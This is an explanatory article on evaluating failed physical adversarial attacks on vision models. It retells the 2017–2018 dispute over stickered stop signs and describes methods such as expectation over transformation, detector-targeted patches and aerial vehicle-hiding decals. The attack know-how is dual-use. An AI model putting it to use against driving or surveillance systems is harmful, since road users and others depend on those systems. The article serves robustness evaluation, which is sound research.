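# Evaluating negative results for physical-world adversarial attacks on vision systems

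## What a failed physical attack can mean

A physical adversarial attack alters a real object so that a computer vision model misidentifies it through a camera. In the standard example, a few printed stickers on a stop sign cause a car's software to mislabel the sign or miss it entirely, while a human driver still recognizes it. Researchers stage such attacks to learn how vision models perform outside the laboratory, and the attacks often fail. An attack can fail because nothing the attacker could print would have worked, because the researchers did not find a sticker that would have worked, or because they found one but their test did not detect its effect. All three cases produce the same negative result, but they support very different conclusions about the model.

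Researchers first found the weakness behind these attacks in digital images. In 2013, two groups, one around Christian Szegedy and one around Battista Biggio, independently found an effective way to produce adversarial examples, which are inputs that closely resemble ordinary ones but cause a model to give a wrong output. Both used the model's gradients, which describe how the output shifts as each pixel changes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) recounts this history in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Physical versions followed within a few years, including printed eyeglass frames that defeated face recognition and black and white stickers that caused a model to mislabel road signs.

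### Models, patches and access

A classifier gives one label to a whole image, while a detector draws a box around each object in a scene and labels each box. According to NIST, detectors are harder to attack because the attacker has to defeat the labelling in many boxes of different scales. An attack is untargeted if the attacker will accept any wrong answer, and targeted if the attacker needs a particular one. An attacker may try to make a detector miss a real object or report one that isn't there.

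Researchers count attack success differently. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) defines attack success rate as the number of adversarial examples that cause an error, divided by the total number of adversarial examples. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) counts only inputs that the model handled correctly before the attack. The stricter count is better for physical tests, because a model that cannot recognise a distant sign will fail on it with or without a sticker, and the looser count includes that failure as a successful attack.

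The usual physical attack is a patch, a bounded printed pattern on or near an object. Brown and colleagues introduced the idea. According to *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), their central finding was that one limited region of an image can dominate a classifier's prediction whatever else is in the scene.

The attacker's knowledge of the model matters a great deal. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which makes the search for a good pattern far more efficient. With query access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. An attacker with neither can still try a transfer attack, which means building the pattern on a substitute model, called a surrogate, and hoping it also works on the target.

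### From design to system action

Suppose an attacker wants a driving system to ignore a stop sign. The attacker first optimises a pattern against a model, usually for its average effect over many simulated views (a technique called expectation over transformation), then prints it and sticks it on the sign. As a car approaches, its camera photographs the sign repeatedly, a detector processes each frame, and the rest of the driving software decides whether to brake.

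Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, condense the middle of this chain into a formula. If δ is the digital pattern, the model receives

x + R(M(δ), c),

where x is the original input, M stands for manufacture, R for re-sampling by the camera and c for the conditions at the time. Both M and R lose information. A printer with low resolution drops fine detail, and so does a poor camera, a long distance or bad light. The losses can be fatal to the attack. In the experience of *TRAP* (2026), a patch that researchers optimise only in the digital domain generally stops working once they print it.

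An attack that makes the model give a wrong output can still fail to change what the whole system does. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, printed full-size stop signs carrying attacks from earlier papers and filmed them along a driving path, from 45 metres away to 4. They measured how often four detectors found the sign in each of nine distance bands, then fed those rates into a driving simulator that included object tracking, planning and control. The most effective attack had a success rate of 71.2% on its detector, but none of the attacks caused the simulated car to run the stop sign in ten runs at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 miles per hour.

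Braking distance explains much of this. At 30 miles per hour the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and one of the attacks still left the sign detectable in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, so the system was already tracking it in time. The 71.2% figure also overstates the attack's effect. It matches the unweighted average of the miss rates over the nine distance bands, and the detector that produced it never found even the clean sign beyond 20 metres. The same average for the clean sign is about 66%, so the patch itself accounts for about five percentage points.

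Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found another obstacle in road tests of commercial cars, described in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. These cars commonly remember a detected sign until they have driven past it. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when a detection could enter the memory, while an attack that creates a false sign needs to succeed only once. Some hiding attacks with success rates of roughly 50% to 90% on older measures drop to 6.6% or less when the calculation accounts for this memory, even if the attacker has white-box access.

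Physical attacks can change how a vehicle steers. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), researchers programmed a vehicle to drive straight ahead, then showed it a sequence of patches designed to steer it left, right and straight. The steering followed the patches in both test environments. The researchers displayed the patterns on a phone screen, so the patterns did not have to remain effective after printing.

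### The explanations stated exactly

Let x be a physical object, such as a stop sign with a particular patch on it. Let r(x) be the probability that the model errs on x over a stated distribution of viewing conditions (distance, angle, lighting and camera). The threat model is the set of stated limits on what the attacker may alter, by how much, with what knowledge and under which viewing conditions. The feasible set contains every object the attacker could make within those limits. Let r* be the highest r(x) in the feasible set, and let τ be the error rate at which an attack counts as working.

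A null result is an experiment in which the attack did not succeed, or succeeded no more often than its control. The barrier explanation for it is

r* < τ,

meaning that no object within the attacker's limits would have worked. The search explanation is

r* ≥ τ, but r(x₀) < τ,

where x₀ is the object that the attacker actually built. A working object exists, and the attacker's method, compute or model access did not lead to it.

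The simulated stop-sign runs turned out to support the search explanation. After finding no violations, Wang and colleagues redesigned the attack around the sizes at which a sign appears to an approaching car and the distances at which braking is decisive. The rate of stop-sign violations rose by around 70%. It would have been wrong to attribute the earlier result to a barrier in the driving system, but the evidence available at the time would not have revealed the error.

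The remaining possibility is that the test could not have registered a success. The null result then gives no information about r(x₀), which may lie on either side of τ. For example, a car with sign memory keeps showing a sign on its dashboard after detecting it once. A researcher who wants to know whether the car's sign detector errs, but scores the test by the dashboard display, will record a failed attack even if the detector misses the sign in most frames. Testing with too few photographs can also miss an attack's effect. A patch with a 10% chance of working in each photograph will produce no error in ten independent photographs about 35% of the time.

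Under these definitions, the experimenter chooses the spread of viewing conditions and the threshold, and either choice can turn a success into a null. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, attached printed patches to seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and photographed them from many positions. The patches worked in 45.26% of all photographs. They worked in 62.57% of those taken nearly face-on from less than a metre away, but in only 0.19% of those taken from the same distance at an angle of 45 degrees or more. With τ at 50%, these patches succeed for a camera that stays close and in front, but fail over the full spread. The effect of angle also depends on distance, since the patches worked in 66.89% of the steep views taken from one to three metres away. An experimenter who samples views for convenience has little idea which r(x) the result describes.

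The threshold for counting an attack as successful can matter just as much. *CAAP* (2026), a test of patches on palmprint recognition, counts an identity as successfully attacked in its untargeted trials if the model misreads at least one of 20 photographs. If each photograph had an independent 5% chance of being misread, an identity would meet that threshold about 64% of the time, but would almost never meet one that required errors in half of the photographs. Either rule can be appropriate, depending on the system. The lenient rule fits a door lock that allows unlimited attempts, while the strict rule fits an attack that must make a car miss a sign in frame after frame.

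A low threshold makes barrier claims harder to sustain and more informative. If the best printable patch would fool a model in 30% of views, there is a barrier at τ = 50%, but few people would call the model safe.

### A barrier is relative to a threat model

Since r* is a maximum over the feasible set, loosening the limits on the attacker can raise it but never lower it. A model that resists large patches in any colour therefore also resists small grey ones under the same viewing conditions, but resistance to small grey patches does not imply resistance to large coloured ones. A claim that a model resists physical attack is incomplete unless it specifies what the attacker may print, where the attacker may place it, and from where the camera will photograph it.

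The driving planners in *Off the Rails* (2026) show how misleading an incomplete account of a failed attack can be. Patches reduced the performance of one planner, GTRS-Dense, by an average of at most 3.3% over a large set of recorded drives. Digital attacks, which change image pixels directly, degraded the same planner badly. *Off the Rails* attributes the small drop to the constraints of universal patch optimisation, in which one pattern has to serve for every scene, and warns against reading the result as general robustness. The warning is sound, but the attribution leaves open why the patches failed. "Constrained" could mean that no single pattern would do much harm in all those scenes, which is a barrier, or that the optimiser handled a difficult problem poorly, which is a search failure. The digital results cannot settle this because they concern a different and much larger feasible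 set.

Unlike limits on the object, limits on access to the model do not change r*. An attacker without gradients can still print the same stickers, but is less likely to find a good one. When Wang and colleagues tried transfer attacks on commercial cars, 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack, surrogate and car showed no effect. This result is useful for assessing attackers who work from surrogates, but it is weak evidence about r* because nobody in the experiment could search on the cars' own models. A manufacturer might reasonably care more about the practical finding, as long as it does not mistake secrecy about the parameters for a property of the model.

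### How far a null result should move belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, quantifies the ambiguity. Let p be the probability that the experiment would have produced a success if a working object exists, and assume for now that a true barrier always yields a null result. A null result then multiplies the odds in favour of a barrier by 1/(1 − p).

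If a barrier and a weakness are equally likely at the start, and the attack would find an existing weakness 20% of the time, a null result raises the probability of a barrier from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.8), or about 56%. This is because the attack fails in every case where there is a barrier and in 80% of the cases where there is a weakness. If the attack would find an existing weakness 95% of the time, a null result raises the probability to 1/(1 + 0.05), or about 95%. The table adds intermediate values and a more sceptical starting point.

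| Chance of finding an existing weakness (p) | Barrier after a null, starting from 50% | Barrier after a null, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 56% | 12% |
| 50% | 67% | 18% |
| 80% | 83% | 36% |
| 95% | 95% | 69% |

There is a case for doubting that a failed attack shows robustness. NIST describes a history of published defences that looked strong against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) argues that any defence should be assumed not to be robust by default. But most of that record concerns digital attacks, in which the attacker can set pixels at will. Printers and cameras take away much of this freedom, so it is more plausible from the outset that something real prevents a physical attack from working, though how much more plausible is unclear.

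The value of p depends on the whole experiment, so an insensitive test lowers it just as a poor optimiser does. If a search would find a working patch 80% of the time and the test would register a working patch half of the time, p is 40%, and a null result raises the probability of a barrier from 50% to only about 63%. Ten nulls from ten independent attacks, each with p at 20%, would raise it from 50% to about 90%. Repeating one attack can add much less. If the attack cannot cope with, say, a model's colour preprocessing, ten runs will all fail for the same reason, and the last nine will add almost no evidence.

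In practice, a true barrier does not always yield a null. The model sometimes errs by itself, a scorer makes a mistake, or a patch with r(x) just below τ does unusually well by chance. Suppose such false successes occur in 5% of experiments where a barrier exists. The 95% figure for the strong attack hardly changes, and the 56% figure for the weak one falls to about 54%. The effect on positive results is more serious, because a reported success is then strong evidence against a barrier but no longer rules one out.

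Some philosophers would resist the framework itself. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* challenges what it calls the Probabilistic View, the idea that missing evidence counts against a hypothesis when one would strongly expect to find some. The objection comes from paleogeology, where scientists reason from missing evidence even though their chances of finding any were never high. Brewer's alternative account is pragmatic, holding that such reasoning is warranted because it gives researchers a scaffold for investigating auxiliary hypotheses. The two views conflict less than they seem to for adversarial tests. A null result at p = 20% is very weak evidence about the model, but it can still be a good reason to test auxiliary hypotheses about the printer, the camera and the optimiser.

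### Why the burden is unequal

A barrier claim covers every object in the feasible set, including objects that could only be produced by attacks nobody has invented yet. A single feasible object with r(x) ≥ τ refutes it. Because r(x₀) can never exceed r*, each attack that researchers build and measure gives a lower bound on r*. A barrier claim needs an upper bound, which no number of lower bounds can establish.

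*Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) makes the same distinction for digital attacks. A model's accuracy under a particular attack is only an upper bound on its true robustness, because the attack may miss adversarial examples that exist. Checking every candidate is infeasible even in simple cases, since a small greyscale image of a handwritten digit can have more than 10²⁰⁰ neighbours. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) finds the same asymmetry throughout computer security. Watching a system fail can show that it is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure.

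The rule that one success refutes a claim needs some care when the claim is about a rate. Jung and Szyller point out that a single counterexample overturns a certified guarantee, which promises that no permitted change will alter the output, but not a measured robustness rate, which already allows for some failures. The physical barrier claim has features of both. A single object can refute it, but only with enough photographs of that object to estimate r(x) and show that it reaches τ, since one misread frame is compatible with an r(x) of 1%.

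The unequal burden also means that a critic of a claimed barrier only has to show that the attack behind the claim was too weak to have found a working patch, without producing one. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a robustness claim to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. An error in a proof does not show that the theorem is false, but nobody should go on believing the theorem because of that proof.

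A certificate can put a ceiling on r*. It is a mathematical proof that no attack within stated limits changes the output on a given input. Such a proof removes the need to try every attack, but it relies on assumptions about what the attacker cannot do. Herley observes that people discover such an assumption is wrong only when an attack succeeds. A proof about patches that cover 5% of a sign remains valid when an attacker uses a larger patch, but it does not apply to that attack.

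## The stop-sign dispute of 2017 and 2018

The best-documented null result for a physical attack dates from July 2017. Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois printed stop signs altered to fool a detector, and found that the alterations mostly stopped working when the camera moved back. They concluded in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that such alterations posed little threat to autonomous cars. By the following summer, three groups, including one from the same laboratory, had printed stop signs that detectors missed.

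### The first null result

Lu and colleagues photographed 180 stop signs from a car. They cropped the signs from the first 100 photographs and made three altered versions of each, one per gradient-based method. The fast sign method changes every pixel once, by a fixed amount, in the direction that most increases the model's error. The iterative method takes 20 smaller steps, and L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, searches for a small change that also increases the error. They targeted YOLO, a detector that predicts all boxes and labels in a single pass over the image. For comparison, they altered 30 more signs to fool a traffic-sign classifier. They printed everything on A4 paper, photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and recorded how often YOLO found a stop sign.

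| Printed signs | Found at 0.5 m | Found at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 100 clean signs | 65% | 28% |
| Fast sign attack on the detector | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative attack on the detector | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS attack on the detector | 34% | 33% |
| 30 clean signs | 67% | 30% |
| Fast sign attack on the classifier | 47% | 7% |
| Iterative attack on the classifier | 40% | 20% |
| L-BFGS attack on the classifier | 67% | 34% |

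At 1.5 metres, none of the attacks raised the detector's miss rate by more than one percentage point. Lu and colleagues inferred that distance destroys the fine detail the attacks depend on. An approaching car would then misread the sign only over a short stretch of road, and a simple majority vote over recent frames would correct the error.

The results for clean signs weaken this inference. YOLO missed 72% of the clean signs at 1.5 metres, so an attack could have hidden only about 28 of the 100 signs that YOLO would otherwise have detected. If the photographs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the iterative attack's effect on the detection rate at that distance runs from a fall of about 13 percentage points to a rise of about 11. The data are therefore compatible with an attack that hid nearly half of the signs YOLO could otherwise detect.

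At 0.5 metres, where YOLO detected most of the clean signs, the iterative attack cut detection from 65% to 29%. That drop is far too large to be due to chance, so the attack survived printing and photography. The null result holds only for the longer distance.

An A4 sheet is 8.27 inches wide and American stop signs are 18 to 30 inches wide, so photographs taken at the two distances correspond to views of a real sign from roughly 1 to 2 metres and 3 to 5 metres. Both ranges are well short of the roughly 15 metres that Wang and colleagues' simulated car needed to stop from 30 miles per hour.

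A drive-by test covered longer distances. Lu and colleagues fixed poster-sized prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with YOLO running on two frames per second. The detector rarely misread the altered signs, though in one case it labelled a sign as a sports ball in two frames. But they gave no frame counts, and at two frames per second, a car going 25 miles per hour travels more than five metres between frames.

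The search was also weak. Each of the three methods altered a single digital image at a single scale, and none optimised a pattern to work at more than one distance, so the experiment tested whether robustness to distance would appear by accident. The attack on YOLO also pushed all of the detector's outputs towards zero, including the box coordinates, when only the stop-sign scores mattered. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that this "focuses a lot of effort on modifying unrelated objectives". The experiment was unlikely to find a pattern that worked across distances even if one existed, so its failure was only weak evidence of a barrier.

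The table contains a hint that such patterns might exist. The fast sign attack on the classifier worked better from further away, cutting detection at 1.5 metres from 30% to 7%. Those percentages represent only about nine signs and two, but Lu and colleagues plausibly suggested that the patterns made for the classifier were coarser and so easier to see from a distance. An optimiser set to maximise the attack's success at a distance could have searched for coarse patterns directly.

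The paper's text is more cautious than its title. The abstract limits the finding to "current constructions" and leaves open whether anyone could build examples that work under most viewing conditions. But the paper also states that most frames would be read correctly however visible the alteration was, a much broader claim than three single-scale attacks can support.

### Optimising for many views at once

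OpenAI published a reply, *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017), on 17 July, about a week later. Athalye agreed that ordinary adversarial images are fragile. Enlarging one by a factor of 1.002 restored the correct label. He then showed that an attacker can make robust adversarial images by optimising for robustness.

The method is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and Sutskever (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, set out formally. An ordinary targeted attack looks for an altered image x′ that maximises the probability of a chosen wrong label y′. EOT maximises the average over a whole distribution T of transformations, such as zooms, rotations and changes of brightness:

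maximise E[log P(y′ | t(x′))] over x′, with t drawn from T,

subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here x is the original image, and the constraint means that no pixel may change by more than ε. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so at each step the optimiser can draw a few random transformations and follow the mean of their gradients. A physical test measures the error rate r(x), but each error either happens or doesn't, which gives the optimiser no useful gradient. The logarithm of the probability is a smooth substitute.

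Athalye and Sutskever compared three ways of making a classifier label a picture of a cat as an oil filter at every zoom from 1× to 5×. An ordinary attack worked only at 1×. An attack optimised for five fixed zoom levels worked at those five but failed between them, so an evaluator who tested only those five would have scored it as a complete success. EOT, which optimised over randomly drawn zooms, worked across the whole range.

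An expanded version followed on 30 October. The mean success rate was 96.4% across 1,000 images, each tested under 1,000 random transformations. The researchers also 3D-printed a turtle optimised to look like a rifle to the classifier, and a baseball optimised to look like an espresso. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from various viewpoints, some other wrong object in 16 and a turtle in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 photographs, some other wrong object in 31 and a baseball in 10. Because the 3D printer reproduced colours poorly, the researchers included random colour errors among the transformations.

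These results refuted the general idea that changing the viewpoint defeats adversarial objects. They did not settle the stop-sign question, because the target was a classifier and the turtle's optimisation covered a narrow range of distances. The farthest simulated camera was only 1.2 times as far from the turtle as the nearest, whereas distances in the Illinois photographs varied by a factor of three.

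EOT can also fail because no solution exists, in which case a better optimiser would not help. This happens if ε is too small or the range of transformations is too wide. The researchers give the example of a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, which no pattern could survive. The changes in view as a car approaches are far less destructive, but in the autumn of 2017 nobody had shown that a printed pattern could fool a detector throughout the approach.

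### The second null result

The next test used another group's signs. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) had put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, causing a classifier to label it a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign. The attack succeeded from all 15 camera positions in the laboratory, at distances from 5 to 40 feet, and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car. The researchers had cropped each image to the sign by hand before classifying it.

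In October, the Illinois group ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on these images and videos. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object and then labels each region. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) reports that both detectors found the sign in every published image and, in the videos, found the altered signs about as well as real ones. The paper gives no frame counts because the group thought the effect too strong to need significance testing.

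This was a transfer attack, because nobody had optimised the stickers against a detector. It showed that these stickers would not hide a sign from these two detectors, but it was weak evidence about the best possible stickers.

Lu and colleagues therefore relied on an argument about how detectors work. Cropping a photograph to the sign and resizing it removes most of the effect of distance and angle, so the stickers were tested under much less variation than they would meet on a road. The classifier worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, whereas each YOLO prediction draws on at least 64 by 64, which might force an attacker to corrupt more of the sign. Detectors can also use the scene around the sign, and they place their boxes imprecisely, so the labelling stage receives the pattern shifted and rescaled in ways the attacker can't control.

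Lu and colleagues also made a more theoretical argument about how a model's errors are arranged. Adversarial images must be rare among natural images, or models would do badly on ordinary tests. For one pattern to fool a model across two viewing angles and a range of scales, those rare errors would have to line up along all three dimensions, and Lu and colleagues saw no reason why they would. They thought it simpler to suppose that hand cropping had removed the variation.

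The turtle, published later that month, counts against this last argument, at least for rotation. Eykholt and colleagues also tested the cropping explanation by randomly cropping their images while keeping most of the sign in view. The attack's success rate in producing the target label fell from 100% to 70% on one classifier and from 80% to 60% on another. Imprecise boxes seem to make an attack harder, but the attack kept most of its effect in this test.

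The October paper did not claim that detectors are "necessarily immune", only that nobody had yet produced evidence of a physical pattern that fools one, though it suggested there were good reasons why such patterns might not exist. The Illinois group also wrote that every attack it knew of was on a classifier, which overlooked relevant work. In March, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) had fooled detectors digitally in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* by optimising against many proposed regions at once, and the Illinois group's own July paper had included digital attacks on YOLO. An attacker who controlled the pixels could therefore already defeat many boxes at once.

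### Printed signs that fooled detectors

Three of the four Illinois authors overturned the result themselves. In December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, optimised a full-sign pattern T against Faster R-CNN by minimising

Φ(T) = (1/N) Σᵢ maxᵦ φ(b).

Here φ(b) is the detector's stop-sign score for box b in frame i. This objective corrects both weaknesses of the July search. The maximum makes the optimiser target the box with the highest score, and the average is taken over N frames from 12 videos filmed while approaching stop signs, so the pattern has to work at many distances.

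On digital video, Faster R-CNN detected the three resulting patterns in 1 of 110, 10 of 110 and 1 of 40 frames, respectively. The researchers then printed the patterns, stuck them to a real sign and drove past it, with a clean sign nearby for comparison.

| Printed pattern | Altered sign found | Clean sign found |
|---|---|---|
| First | 121 of 185 frames (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| Second | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
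| Third, the most extreme | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

Only the third pattern had a clear effect. The clean sign was 20 inches across and the altered ones were 30, which probably lowered the clean sign's detection rate and may have hidden some effect of the first two patterns. The background also mattered. The detector found the sign with the third pattern in 13 of 77 frames against trees, compared with 71 of 77 for the clean sign, but in 48 of 51 frames against the sky at close range. Lu and colleagues suggested that poor contrast with the trees might have contributed to the attack's success.

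The same paper reported another null result. When the researchers confined the pattern to a small region, as a sticker would, the attack worked only occasionally on stop signs and never on faces. Later that month, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) countered this result too, in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*. They posted a video in which YOLO failed to detect a stickered sign until the camera was close, but gave no frame counts.

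Stronger evidence came in April 2018, when *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) adapted EOT to Faster R-CNN. At each step, the attack placed the sign on a background at a random size and position, let the detector propose regions, and pushed the labels of all those regions towards the wrong answer at once. It altered only the red part of the sign, so that people could still read the white lettering.

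Chen and colleagues photographed the printed signs from 15 positions in the laboratory. The detector labelled a sign designed to pass as a person as a person in 87% of the photographs, and failed to identify it as a stop sign in 93%. At five feet and 60 degrees from straight on, the detector recognised all three of the group's strongest designs as stop signs. Chen and colleagues attributed the attack's weakness at steep angles to their optimisation, which had not simulated the distortion those angles cause.

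They then filmed each design from a car, with a real stop sign beside it as a control. The detector found the real sign in every frame. It identified the person design as a stop sign in 1 of 405 frames, and the other two designs in 0 of 445 and 0 of 367. Frames from one drive are far from independent, so these results amount to three successful drives. A clean printed sign would have been a better control, because the Illinois group had noticed in July that a detector picks up even clean prints later than real signs. But late detection of prints cannot easily explain why the detector never recognised two of the designs during the approach.

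Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) published the full account of the sticker attack that summer, in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. They report that their first patterns failed whenever the sign moved to a different part of the image, which they fixed by placing and rotating the sign at random during optimisation. They also penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which produced smoother patterns that worked from further away. The table gives the share of video frames in which each detector missed the sign. The researchers optimised only against YOLO, so the Faster R-CNN column measures transfer.

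| Attack and setting | YOLO missed the sign | Faster R-CNN missed the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Full-sign poster, indoors | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Two stickers, indoors | 85.0% | 58.9% |
| Full-sign poster, outdoors | 72.5% | 40.2% |
| Two stickers, outdoors | 63.5% | 18.9% |

These are raw miss rates with no clean sign for comparison, so it is unclear how many frames the detectors would have missed anyway. The videos also began only 30 feet (about nine metres) from the sign, which is less than the braking distance at 30 miles per hour. They show that stickers can hide a nearby sign from YOLO for most of a short video, but not that a car would run the sign.

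### What fell and what survived

The broad claim of July 2017, that detectors still read most frames correctly however visible the printed alteration, was false. The three ShapeShifter drives refute it for Faster R-CNN. The original null result arose largely because the search failed to find alterations that worked. The successful attacks used the same kind of gradients on the same kind of detector, but their objective covered many views and concentrated on the outputs that mattered.

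Two of the July methods limited the change to any pixel to a fifth of its range. The later attacks were not held to that limit, so their success does not show that a pattern within it would fool a detector from a moving car. The October paper's statement still accurately describes the evidence at the time, although the reasons it gave for expecting a barrier turned out to show only that attacks on detectors are difficult.

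One of those difficulties was that the alterations had to be large and visible. When Chen and colleagues printed a fainter version of their person design, its success rate fell from 87% to 13%. Lu, Sibai and Fabry found that tiny changes could fool a detector on a single image, but only their most extreme pattern clearly worked in print. They speculated that box prediction acts as a natural defence. But the failure of faint patterns is also a null result and, like the first one, could be due to either a robust detector or a weak attack. The group acknowledged that better models of printing and viewing might produce subtler signs that work.

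Transfer between detectors also remained weak, though it varied widely. Chen and colleagues ran seven other detectors on their laboratory photographs. With the person design, one of the seven still found a stop sign in all 15 photographs and another in only one. With the design that had no target label, all seven found a stop sign in at least 12. Eykholt and colleagues measured higher transfer rates indoors, perhaps partly because their version of Faster R-CNN reported only detections with at least 80% confidence, while Chen and colleagues counted anything above 30%.

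More recent work offers a partial explanation. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) measured how digital attacks transfer among 11 vision models. An attack on one version of Faster R-CNN cut the accuracy score from 28.7 to 2.2 for a different detector with the same backbone, the part of the network that extracts visual features. It cut the score only from 31.8 to 17.0 for a Faster R-CNN with a different backbone. But sharing a backbone does not guarantee transfer. One of the seven detectors in the ShapeShifter test had the same type of backbone as the target, and it still found the person design in 11 of 15 photographs.

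Old patterns can also become less effective against new models. In *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of patches that hide pedestrians, three much newer versions of YOLO still found more than 95% of the people (their recall) when tested against several well-known patches built on YOLO's second version. A new patch built on the same old model cut recall to 63.8% on one of the three. For traffic signs, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, attribute the poor transfer of older attacks to overfitting, in which a pattern exploits quirks of the surrogate that other models do not share. Their alternative makes detectors see signs that aren't there, and it succeeded in 83.3% of physical tests on average. Some of the weak transfer of 2018 therefore came from the search methods of the time rather than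 from a fixed property of detectors.

The dispute also left road-sign systems largely untested. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023) points out that the early detector experiments used general-purpose models, which detect stop signs along with many other everyday objects. Those experiments don't establish whether such attacks transfer to the systems in commercial cars.

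This one case is not enough to conclude that null results for physical attacks are usually overturned within a year. The dispute is well known partly because the null result was overturned, and a failed attack that nobody managed to improve on would have attracted less attention. The July, October and December null results are also not independent, since they came from one laboratory and concerned the same object and the same two families of detector. Estimating how often such results are overturned would require a list of null results compiled without regard to whether they held up.

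## Whether the test could have registered a success

A failed attack is evidence about a model only if the test would have revealed a successful one. The model has to recognise the object when nobody attacks it, and an attack already known to work has to succeed when it is printed, photographed and scored in the same way. The researchers also need to know how a plain object of the same size affects the result, and they need enough independent photographs. It makes sense to check these in that order, because more photographs can't make the test informative if the model never recognises the object even without an attack.

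A test session in September 2026 shows how the checks apply to a real null result. A research team optimised a decal in simulation to hide vehicles from models that analyse aerial images. They put the printed decal on two die-cast toy vehicles and took 24 pairs of photographs from almost directly overhead, with each pair showing a vehicle with and without the decal, from the same position and seconds apart. An object's size in a photograph depends on the ratio of its length to its distance, so a toy photographed from close by can stand in for a real vehicle photographed from a drone. The photographs corresponded to views of a real vehicle from altitudes of 11.6 to 49 metres, and 21 of the pairs fell within the simulation's range of 19 to 63 metres. The decal did not hide the vehicle in any of those 21.

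### The clean baseline

The decal team counted a pair only if the detector, RetinaNet, found the vehicle in the clean photograph with at least 50% confidence and an intersection over union of at least 0.5. Intersection over union is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. RetinaNet met both thresholds in 23 of the 24 clean photographs, including all 21 within range. It therefore worked on clean photographs, unlike the detector in the July 2017 stop-sign test, which missed most of the clean signs at the longer distance.

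The same photographs failed this check for a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Only 5 of the 24 clean photographs met the threshold, compared with 1,800 of 2,534 simulated images. The model did worse as the camera moved closer, and all five photographs that passed were among the six most distant. The team reported the physical success rate for this model as undefined, not as zero. If they had divided the number of newly lost vehicles by all 24 photographs, the rate could not have exceeded 21% however well the decal worked, and the model would have looked robust because it was already failing on most of the clean photographs. They recommend checking the clean photographs before a session, which they had not done themselves.

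Counting only the objects the model can find also changes which objects the result describes. In the team's simulations, the segmentation model DeepLabv3 found only 27% of the clean vehicles. The decal looked most effective by far against this model, but its success rate there describes only that 27% and is not comparable with its rate against a model that finds nearly all the vehicles.

### A positive control

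A good clean baseline shows that the camera and detector can register the object, but the test could still miss an effective attack. The printer may flatten the colours the attack depends on, or the scoring may measure the wrong kind of error. A positive control checks for these problems by running an attack that is known to work through the same equipment. The decal team reported no such control.

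*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) included a partial check on whether its test could register a success. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, it tested its patches on life-sized cardboard figures, alongside a patch made with an older published method, a blank screen and a patch of random noise. If the older patch works and the new one doesn't, the equipment is probably not at fault. But the study showed all the patches on a digital screen, so this control could not reveal a problem with a printer.

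A positive control is more useful the more of the test's conditions it shares. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried to fool four versions of the detector Faster R-CNN with a method that others had reported using successfully. They attached patches up to four feet square to the roof of a Jeep, laid others along its route through the Mojave Desert, and filmed 22 videos by drone, mostly from 400 feet. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

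To rule out a mistake in their procedure, the researchers photographed the patches up close with phones and ran the detector on the pictures. It reported many objects that weren't there, which is what the patches were meant to cause. A photograph of a blank white wall produced no detections. The patches also worked when pasted digitally into the desert images. Printing had therefore preserved at least part of the attack, and the detector could respond to it.

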